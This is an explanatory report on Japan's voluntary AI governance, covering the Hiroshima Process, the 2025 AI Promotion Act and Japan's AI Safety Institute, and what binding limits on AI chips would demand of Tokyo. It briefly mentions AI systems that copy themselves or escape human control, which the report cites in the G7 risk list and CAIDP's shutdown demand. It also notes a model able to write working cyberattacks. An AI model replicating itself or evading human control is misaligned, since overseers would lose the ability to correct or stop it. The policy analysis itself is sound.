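# Does Japan's voluntary approach to AI rules predict its stance on binding chip limits?

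## What would a binding limit on AI chips ask of Japan?

Since 2023 Japan has promoted international rules for artificial intelligence, nearly all of them voluntary. That year, as chair of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, it started the Hiroshima Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. At home, parliament passed an AI law in 2025 that carried no penalties as enacted. Lawyers call rules like these, which have no legal penalty behind them, soft law. Hard law means rules that a state can enforce through orders, fines or other penalties. Japan has also favoured interoperable rules, which differ between countries but fit together, so that one safety evaluation or company report counts in several countries.

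A binding limit on AI chips would be an intrusive form of hard law. Several research groups have proposed that states agree to restrict how many of these chips factories make, or how many anyone may hold or link together. Japan supplies much of the machinery and material for making the chips, so its government would eventually have to consider such a proposal. Japan has experience with binding rules in this industry, having required export licences for advanced chipmaking tools since 2023.

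### Chips, compute and three ways to limit them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers have built frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, in large part by using more compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. Compute is also easier to police than ideas, because chips are expensive physical objects made in very few factories.

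An output cap limits how many AI chips factories may make in a period. It doesn't affect chips already in use, including about 20.2 million frontier chips, according to the Epoch AI count used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A stockpile limit restricts how many chips a country or company may hold, including those already in use, provided someone can count them. A cluster-size limit restricts how many chips an owner may link into one system. The total can still be large, because the limit is meant to prevent concentration, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together.

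### What the published proposals contain

The most fully drafted proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty text with fifteen articles. The treaty measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days after the treaty takes effect. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval.

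The numbers depend on each other. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in an eight-bit number format perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster therefore could not practically reach the prohibited level. The ceiling is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect to revise the figures, since the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year.

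The draft also provides for a cap on output but gives no figure. Under Article VI, a council initially made up of the United States and China could limit total annual production of AI chips, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The aim is to stop a country from building up enough hardware to leave the treaty and race ahead. The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country can hold, and existing chips could keep running under inspection.

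Al Ramiah and colleagues give production caps a more central role. In their scheme, the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would allot quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. They model this on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and the output targets of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They don't propose a specific number of chips either.

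Even among people who want hardware controls, few propose production caps. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include them, and those two are also the only ones with export controls on factory equipment. (Koopmanschap co-wrote one of them.) Seven include a registry of where chips are, and seven include on-site inspectors. On that evidence, a future negotiator is more likely to ask Tokyo for a chip registry and inspections than for a production quota.

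### Why Japan's consent matters

Japan fabricates few AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, using a 2021 figure. Japan's chip factories spent $9.5 billion on tools in 2025, or 7 percent of the $135.1 billion spent worldwide, according to the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ (2026)). Because that spending covers every kind of chip, it is only a rough measure of Japan's chip manufacturing and a poor guide to AI chips. Japan has a much larger share of equipment sales, with about 30 percent of world revenue, second to the United States, according to the trade site SemiMedia.

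A chip factory, or fab, starts with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine deposits a thin film on it and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. A lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern through a mask, a developing machine washes away part of the resist, etching tools cut the pattern into the film, and cleaning tools remove the residue. The cycle repeats many times. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and materials.

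Published market shares for Japan's suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials are incomplete. The Shashi's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an undated profile on a Japanese corporate-history site, gives percentages for some tools but describes others only in words. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*, also undated, takes its photoresist figure from the market-research firm QYResearch. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) is the best recent overview of the suppliers of wafers, gases and deposition tools, but it names firms without giving their shares.

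| Step or input | Japanese suppliers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO | Among five firms with about 90% of the world market (2021 figure) |
| Deposition | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric | Tokyo Electron is a leading supplier beside the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Top-tier share, no percentage (The Shashi) |
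| Photoresist for EUV | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical | About 90% together (Digital Today) |
| Inspection of EUV masks | Lasertec | Sole supplier (The Shashi) |
| Cleaning | SCREEN Holdings | "World-class", no percentage (The Shashi) |
| Cutting wafers into chips | DISCO | About 80% (The Shashi) |
| Process gases | None among the leading names | Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products lead |

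Photoresist is Japan's strongest source of leverage here. *Trends in High-End Photoresists* (Murashige, 2023), a Mizuho Bank study, notes that Japanese makers entered the market late and now hold a large share of it. Gases are the weakest source and probably don't belong on a list of Japanese chokepoints.

All this probably gives Japan only a secondary role. Koopmanschap and Barten's tracking scheme relies on non-Japanese companies: TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced logic chips, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and ASML. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring in much the same places. A limit could also hardly work by withholding Japanese resist or wafers from existing fabs, because the same materials go into phone chips and many other products. Counting AI chips as they leave TSMC would be far more precise.

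Japan could not run a cap alone, but it could do a good deal to undermine one because of its role in building new capacity. A fab needs complete, qualified production lines, with spare parts and service engineers, and the big toolmakers' products complement one another more than they compete. If Tokyo stayed outside an agreement and its firms sold freely, a country that wanted to escape the cap could buy much of what it needed from Japan. If Tokyo joined, that country would struggle to equip a modern fab even if it obtained scanners.

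### What Tokyo would have to do

For an output cap, Japan's work would begin with exports, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) already licenses. Under the MIRI draft, however, every sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even between two members or inside one, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, with no presumption of approval. A Tokyo Electron shipment to a fab in South Korea would thus depend on a Chinese vote in a council where Japan would initially have no seat. Scher and colleagues leave room for states with "specific leverage over AI development" to join that council, and Japan's toolmakers would give it a fair claim to a seat.

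The treaty would cover materials less directly, as "key inputs" that its technical body would monitor. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further and includes silicon wafers among the goods that states might restrict. Rationing materials would be new for METI, which would have to decide how much resist or how many wafers a friendly country's fabs need for their permitted output.

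A cap would also apply to chips made in Japan. Al Ramiah and colleagues envisage production licences, with fines or loss of the licence for makers that exceed their quotas. Inspectors would check output, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes cameras in fabs, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. Japan makes few AI chips today, but the government is paying to increase output through the state-backed chipmaker Rapidus and a growth plan that puts ¥101.6 trillion into AI and chips (Yu, 2026, *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*).

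A stockpile limit would shift the burden from chip manufacturers to chip owners. The Japanese government would first need to know who in Japan has AI chips, so it would have to legally require cloud companies, laboratories and universities to report theirs. Article V of the MIRI draft offers a possible model for these reports, although the draft uses them for monitoring and sets no ceiling. A register would list chips in covered clusters by location, type and serial number, with updates every 90 days and 14 days' notice before any chip moves. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Nobody currently has a full count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and the rest include an unknown number with no known owner.

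A cluster-size limit would reach furthest into Japanese institutions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the duty to declare chips would extend well beyond the big data centres. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access and could require slower connections between chips, which hamper training but still let people use finished models. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A training run above 10²² FLOP in Japan would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

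Foreign governments could not check much of this from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Below that size, verification depends on domestic authorities, with their sales records, reporting requirements and search powers. A code of conduct would not give them those powers. Interoperability would not help much either, because it lets each country choose its own approach, and a limit on chips fails if one country chooses to have none.

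### No request and no official answer

As of mid-November 2026, no government appears to have proposed a chip limit to Japan, though one could have done so privately, and no Japanese official appears to have spoken publicly about such a limit. The closest official remark came from Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad. He explained Japan's refusal to sign a French-sponsored text on AI security by saying that it was too early to prejudge any specific approach, and he did not mention chips.

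The declarations Japan has signed concern who gets the technology. In December 2025 it joined the American-led Pax Silica declaration on trusted supply chains for AI and critical minerals (The Korea Times, 2025). In November 2026 it and nine others signed a declaration on keeping sensitive AI supply-chain technology from hostile states. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes that declaration as a message to China and mentions no limit on what the signatories themselves may make or own. An undated joint statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs backs a "pro-growth" regulatory environment for AI, which is in tension with a production cap but does not rule one out.

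The silence is partly due to the proposed order of negotiations. MIRI suggests that the United States and China negotiate first and other countries join later. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they kept that concession in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett 2026). Until someone makes Japan an offer, its response can only be inferred from its conduct on other issues.

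## What did Japan build in the Hiroshima Process, and why is it voluntary?

The Hiroshima Process is Japan's main attempt at writing international AI rules, and it went from a vague mandate to an agreed text in just over five months. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders promised to look for "potential gaps and fragmentation in global technology governance" (quoted in Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards*). They told their ministers to form a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, in cooperation with the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental expert forum. The instruction, reprinted by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), called for "discussions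 on generative AI by the end of this year" and did not mention rules.

Over the summer, the OECD compiled the risks that most concerned G7 members, including disinformation, copyright, privacy and security. On 7 September, the G7 digital ministers (2023) welcomed that report and published ten draft principles. They described a code for developers as "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" because models were improving quickly. They left copyright and data protection for further work, and the final text covers them in an eleventh item.

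On 30 October 2023, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code and called on developers to commit to the code. Hideki Murai, Japan's deputy chief cabinet secretary, called the agreement a "great achievement" for Japan as chair, according to Arab News (2023). In December, G7 ministers added principles for everyone who builds or uses AI.

### The eleven actions

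The guiding principles are eleven short aims, and the code turns them into actions for companies and other organisations that develop advanced AI. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, governments ask developers to:

1. test systems for risks throughout development, with outside testers as well as their own, and reduce the risks they find;
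2. watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish the capabilities, limits and test results of each significant new system;
4. share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. protect servers, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from intruders and insiders;
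7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks;
8. invest in research on safety and on reducing harm to society;
9. give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. contribute to international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and copyright.

The code is "voluntary guidance", and phrases such as "as appropriate" soften many of the actions. Jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to putting it into practice. Under its firmest passage, which comes before the list of actions, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, undermine democratic values or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". No institution is responsible for deciding when a system has breached this provision.

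In 2023 the G7 presented the code as interim voluntary guidance, although it is usually described as an alternative to regulation. The G7 asked organisations to follow the code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Signing it did not commit Japan to a view on whether binding law should follow.

None of the eleven actions limits compute, chips or the size of a cluster. The sixth comes nearest, but it concerns who can get into a server room. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems" and has no numerical threshold of the kind in the MIRI draft treaty. Its list of risks includes models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to what worries people who want chip limits. The G7 responded by asking developers to test for and mitigate that risk.

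The Hiroshima Process did not address hardware, but this is weak evidence about Japan's attitude to chip limits. The working group dealt with the conduct of organisations that develop AI, and nothing in the published record suggests that Japan rejected a proposal for a hardware rule.

### How the reporting framework works

The code included no way to check whether companies followed it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code's use by organisations that choose to apply it. The result is a questionnaire with a public archive.

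Developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI may all volunteer to take part, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participants answer structured questions based on the eleven actions. In the first version, these questions covered seven areas, which the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists as risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. The current version separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each answers the questions that fit its role.

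Before submitting its answers, the organisation must confirm that it has internal approval, and it must leave out confidential, proprietary and personal information. The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publishing them in full under the organisation's name. Participants receive recognition under a Hiroshima Process brand, with a disclaimer that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code.

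The OECD invites participants to update their reports every year and uses the submissions for occasional studies. The framework has no inspectors or penalties. A company that exaggerates its safety work might embarrass itself, but the OECD has no procedure for correcting the report. If a company stops reporting, the only consequence within the framework is that the archive has no new entry from it.

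### Who has reported

Published counts of the reports differ, mainly because organisations kept submitting them after the first deadline.

| Stage | Date | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | July to September 2024 | 20, from 10 countries |
| First publication | April 2025 | 19 |
| Reports in the OECD's study | September 2025 | 20 |
| All reports published in 2025 | December 2025 | 25 |
| Reports published since October 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 35 |

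The pilot figure comes from the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The framework opened in February 2025. The OECD's current web page refers to 25 reports "analysed" in its 2025 study, but the abstract of that study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, gives 20. According to the publication dates in the archive, 20 reports were online by the end of May 2025. The other five, from Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys, were published between October and December, too late for the study.

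Version 2.0 came out on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency, with a simpler form meant to attract small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By 19 November, fewer than half had a report in the archive. The French model developer Mistral AI had pledged but not filed. Amazon had reported in 2025 but not under the new version.

Who reports seems to depend a good deal on the host country. No French organisation reported in 2025, but in 2026, when France held the chair, French organisations filed ten of the 35 reports, more than any other country's. Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025 and eight of the 35 in 2026. The archive contains no reports from Italy, whose presidency commissioned the framework, or from Britain. A plausible explanation is that firms take part when their own government asks them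 to, which would make the system depend on continued political effort.

Several of the most important AI developers have no reports in the archive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both rounds, but the archive has nothing from Meta, xAI, Apple or any Chinese developer. Nvidia and Tokyo Electron are also absent, which is understandable because the questions concern the development and use of AI systems. Still, the framework has brought in few of the companies that a chip limit would affect most directly.

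### Friends and partners

Japan also wanted countries outside the G7 to support the process. In May 2024 it launched the Friends Group, which any supportive country can join without taking on legal duties. By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions. A parallel Partners' Community for companies and international organisations began in February 2025 with 16 members and had grown to 38.

The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) records that 34 members, about half the total, took part, and that nine countries participated at ministerial level.

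The meeting ended with an action plan of voluntary projects, mostly workshops, training and exchanges of good practice. The plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) also includes a study of interoperability, which helps show what Tokyo means by the word in practice. Japan and Singapore will compare the Hiroshima code with the AI governance guide used by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and identify which parts correspond. Neither side needs to change its own rules for the study to succeed. Fayston Preparatory School, a South Korean school that has also filed reports with the OECD, plans a similar comparison for educational institutions.

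In the plan, compute is something countries need more of. The United Nations Development Programme offers to help 14 governments expand infrastructure in Africa, partly through access to compute. The project closest to the concerns behind chip limits is a workshop by SaferAI, a European non-profit, on modeling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI.

### Why Tokyo chose voluntary rules

Of the three main reasons Japanese and G7 statements give for the approach, the speed of the technology comes up most often. In her message to the March 2026 meeting, Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, urged governments not to fall behind the "extremely rapid" evolution of AI (Takaichi 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). She cited the process again in November 2026, when Japan declined to sign the French-sponsored text on AI security.

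Speed is a good explanation for why the G7 chose a code in 2023, since seven governments could agree on one within months, whereas Japan's own AI law did not pass until 2025. Speed is a less convincing reason for leaving the code as it is. Soft law can be quick to revise, and the G7 called the code a "living document" that it would review and update as necessary. But *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, includes a detailed chronology to spring 2026 that shows no revision of the code itself. The reporting questionnaire has changed, and now covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

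The second reason is that G7 members have different legal systems. In 2023 the EU was already negotiating a binding AI law, and Japan had nothing comparable. The ministers' September statement therefore allowed for "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments" or a mixture. In December, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the leaders committed to promoting interoperability between their frameworks. Hiroki Habuka, a legal scholar at Kyoto University who previously worked at METI, sees value in this kind of agreement. His paper with Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describes the December package as the first that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on for AI, and a promising sign of international alignment.

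The remaining reason the process is voluntary is economic growth. Takaichi told the Friends Group that she had made AI "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy", and that promoting innovation required a "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI ecosystem. On this view, safety rules are useful because they help people trust AI enough to adopt it. A rule that slowed the industry would be much harder to justify on the same grounds.

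The G7 decides by consensus, so a binding code would have needed six other governments to agree, and the voluntary form of the 2023 texts could have come from any of them. Two other pieces of evidence point more clearly to Japan's own preference for voluntary rules. Takaichi recalled that in 2016, as communications minister, she had proposed international discussions on AI that led to guidelines for research and development, so Japan's habit of favoring voluntary rules predates generative AI. Japan also created the Friends Group, and again chose a voluntary arrangement, though it had more freedom over the group's design than over the code.

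### Do unverified reports change anything?

CAIDP, a member of the Hiroshima Process's Partners' Community, has praised the first company reports as a step towards accountability. But in June 2025 it told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked for enforceable laws based on the Hiroshima principles and an obligation to shut down AI systems that escape human control.

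The reports give critics some support, because it is hard to tell from them alone which developer manages risk better. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributes the wide variation among them partly to the questionnaire's unstructured form. The appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), lists reports of between 9 and 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, while Anthropic's ran to 10 pages and Fayston Preparatory School's to 14. Length is a crude measure, and Anthropic publishes much more about its models elsewhere.

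Hersey also notes that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This complicates the case for soft law. If a binding European law prompted some of the practices companies described in their voluntary reports, the reports can't show that a voluntary code alone would have produced them.

The OECD replies that reporting helps the companies that do it. Participants told it that the work clarified responsibilities and let them compare themselves with their peers. On its website, the OECD adds that the exercise improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. In announcing its 2025 study, the OECD (2025) also pointed to increasingly sophisticated methods for testing models and reducing risk.

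These benefits are believable, but the evidence for them is thin. The participants chose to take part and assessed themselves, and the organisation reporting the results also runs the framework. Nobody appears to have compared companies before and after they joined, or with similar companies that stayed out. The framework is better defended on the more modest ground that its archive puts companies' claims on record in their own names, where journalists, customers and regulators can check them later. There is also now a proposal to count such reports towards legal duties in Japan.

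### What the design reveals about Tokyo's preferences

In the Hiroshima Process, Japan repeatedly accepted weak commitments in return for wide participation. It could bring 66 countries and regions into the Friends Group because joining required almost nothing of them. The published plans for chip limits would instead start with a few states that accept strict obligations and inspection.

The process also places its expectations on companies. Governments encourage, convene and publicise, but they have promised one another very little about their own conduct. A chip agreement would require the Japanese state to make promises to other states and answer for its companies' compliance. The Hiroshima Process doesn't show whether Tokyo would do that for AI.

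Of the measures in the chip proposals, a register of who holds chips looks most like something Japan already supports, because both rely on companies reporting about themselves. But the OECD asks companies to leave confidential information out of their Hiroshima reports, and a useful register would consist largely of such information. A register would also need everyone to report. Of the nine Japanese organisations that filed a Hiroshima report in 2025, six had filed again by 19 November 2026. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not, although all three had pledged to. Six out of nine is respectable for a voluntary scheme, but a chip register with a third of its entries missing could not show whether Japan was keeping to a limit.

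## What powers do the 2025 AI Promotion Act and Japan's AI Safety Institute have?

Filling the gaps in a chip register would take a law that requires companies to provide the missing information. The AI Promotion Act, Japan's first law specifically for AI, doesn't do that. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which opened in February 2024 and seems the natural inspector, has no regulatory powers. It studies how to test AI systems and advises ministries and companies.

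### What the Act requires, and of whom

The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), in the government's English version from Japanese Law Translation, has 28 articles, most of which assign work to the state. The government must promote research, train specialists, educate the public and write guidelines that fit international norms. Article 13, which requires the guidelines, is the Act's link to the Hiroshima Process.

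Article 12 bears more directly on chips because it obliges the government to promote the expansion of large-scale computing facilities and make them widely available to researchers and companies. A chip limit that left room for growth could be compatible with this duty, but a government that signed one would still be restricting something its own AI law requires it to promote.

Article 7 sets out the main duties of companies. Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business should try to become more efficient through it, and "must cooperate" with measures that national and local governments take under the Act. Only the cooperation is a firm duty, and the Act provides for no fine, order or other consequence if a company breaches it. The Act also makes no distinction by size, and its definition of AI covers any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, so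 the same articles apply to a call-centre chatbot and a frontier model.

The AI Strategy Headquarters drafts the national AI plan and coordinates the ministries' work. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. Under Article 25, it can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it may also ask companies and other private parties to cooperate.

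The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025. A council of about forty officials from across government and a team of academic experts appointed by the prime minister now work under it, according to the law firm White & Case in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. Since every minister has a seat, the headquarters would be a reasonable place to settle a question like chip limits, which would involve trade, defence and foreign policy.

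The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), classes the Act as binding, while Inoue and Kamata (2025) call it non-binding in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, an article for the International Bar Association. Both descriptions are defensible because the Act places duties on the government but gives nobody a way to enforce a duty against a company.

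### What happens when a company refuses

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an investigative power. Under it, the government collects information on AI trends at home and abroad, and analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give guidance, advice and information to those involved.

If an American company's image generator were producing sexual deepfakes of people in Japan, officials might ask the company for its safety tests and complaint records. The text of the Act leaves unclear whether it applies to companies abroad, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a lawyer's summary, reports that discussions in the Diet made clear that it should.

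If the company declines, it has arguably breached Article 7, but officials can't fine it under the Act, search its offices or order it to hand over the records. The AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, can then ask for cooperation in its own name. That request is harder to ignore, but the company can still refuse.

Officials can also finish their analysis without the company's help, using victims' complaints and their own tests of the image generator. Japan AISI plans to provide technical support for Article 16 studies and expects to cover harms such as deepfakes. The government can then advise the company to block certain requests, for example, but the company may ignore the advice.

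Publicly naming companies is probably the strongest tool left. According to Chambers, the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations when it considers this necessary. Article 16 doesn't mention publishing names, so the power seems to rest on its closing phrase, which allows "other necessary measures". Kosterit (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, notes that many observers expect the government to rely on this.

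Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, informal instructions that firms usually follow even though they aren't legally binding. A domestic supplier that wants public contracts has good reason to comply, but a foreign developer with few Japanese customers has much less.

After that, the government would need to use a different law or pass a new one. Article 10 obliges it to take the legislative measures needed to promote AI. Supplementary Article 2 obliges it to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if necessary, but sets no deadline. Inoue and Kamata suggested that ministries might eventually issue binding rules under delegated authority. That authority would have to come from elsewhere, because Article 28 leaves only matters concerning the headquarters to cabinet orders. By November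 2026 the government had chosen to amend the Act to add penalties, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*.

### Laws that already bind AI companies

AI companies in Japan are still subject to general law, some of which has real force. Inoue and Kamata focus on copyright and personal data.

Under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, a developer may use protected works to train a model without permission if the purpose is data analysis and the output doesn't reproduce the works' expression. A developer who tunes a model to imitate a particular style can lose this protection. If a model's output closely resembles a work in its training data, the law presumes the model drew on that work unless the developer proves otherwise. Remedies include injunctions, removal of data sets and, in extreme cases, destruction of the model.

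Regulators have been gentler on personal data. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, gave OpenAI a formal but not legally binding warning about its transparency and safeguards. As of July 2025, the commission had issued no further public warnings and taken no specific enforcement action against AI developers. It was considering looser consent rules for data used to produce statistics, a category broad enough to include AI development.

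These laws show that Japan accepts penalties and court orders where AI harms an identifiable person or owner. A Japanese court could in principle order a company to destroy a model that copies protected works. But neither law limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model or how many chips it may own.

### Why the government chose a law without penalties

Japan could have ended up with a stricter law. According to Kosterit, the government signalled in early 2024 that it preferred strong regulation, in line with the EU's AI Act and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Major countries then began to see strict rules as an obstacle to innovation, and Japan's position changed with theirs.

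The Cabinet Office set up a study group in July 2024. In its interim report of 4 February 2025, the group recommended promoting innovation while reducing risks, and proposed stronger central coordination, safety assessments and government surveys of serious incidents. White & Case found that the Act largely follows the group's recommendations.

The official rationale is mainly domestic. The Cabinet Office explains on its web page about the law that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the risks. A law with heavy obligations might have eased the anxiety, but the government feared it would leave Japan further behind. Kosterit cites some experts who believe the government deliberately left out enforcement to avoid deterring investment. Inoue and Kamata add that this approach suited an administrative tradition of often choosing guidance over punishment.

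Kosterit's article is a short overview that doesn't trace individual ministers' decisions, so the claim about foreign influence is an interpretation, though a plausible one. The claim matters for chip limits. If Tokyo softened its plans partly because other governments did, its preference for voluntary rules is less fixed than the Hiroshima Process makes it look. A preference based on habit and worry about competitiveness would be harder to change.

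After the Act passed, both chambers of the Diet adopted non-binding resolutions urging stronger measures against deepfakes and other harmful uses of generative AI.

### The Basic Plan and its revision

The Act's main product so far is the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. According to White & Case's summary, the government admits that Japan trails comparable countries in AI investment and has been slow to adopt the technology. It hopes AI will help with population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. It therefore plans to speed up the use of AI, strengthen development in Japan, lead in international AI governance and adapt society to the technology.

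The official English text of the Cabinet Office's plan (2026) sets the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The plan treats safety and transparency as ways to "dispel public anxiety" so that people will use AI more. This matches Sanae Takaichi's argument to the Hiroshima Friends Group that safety supports growth. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 similarly allocated only ¥1.1 billion of ¥502.7 billion to AI governance.

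Four days before the cabinet adopted the plan, the headquarters issued the guidelines that Article 13 requires. They recommend that companies manage AI risks throughout a system's life, be transparent with those affected, ensure adequate safety and keep their services running. They aren't legally binding. The plan isn't binding on companies either, but ministries must carry it out and the government must review it at least once a year.

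The first revision came sooner than that. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Japan published a draft revision on 19 June, and the cabinet approved the final version on 14 July, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today, citing Japan's Mainichi Shimbun.

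The biggest reported change in the revised plan concerns cyberattacks. The plan includes stronger security for critical infrastructure operators and help for software suppliers to find and fix weaknesses earlier. The government also wants to use advanced AI to defend finance, electricity and telecommunications. Jiji Press reported that the June draft had added support for tools that detect AI-generated content. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft had also added closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on misuse.

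The revision gave officials no new powers over AI companies, because a cabinet plan cannot do so. Asia Today describes the revision as a move beyond corporate self-regulation, which fairly describes the government's mood. None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute. If anything, the June draft gave Tokyo another reason to want more compute, since it tied the use of autonomous AI directly to Japan's economic, defence and technological strength.

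### Japan AISI's mandate and resources

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of Japan AISI in December 2023, a month after Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under METI and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research bodies take part in its work, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The institute supports the government with research and standards, acts as a hub for AI safety work in Japan, and cooperates with its counterparts abroad.

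In practice, the AI Safety Institute mostly produces guidance. Its main publications include guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Others cover data quality, AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with its source code. It also helps METI and the communications ministry update the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the government's main voluntary guidance for companies.

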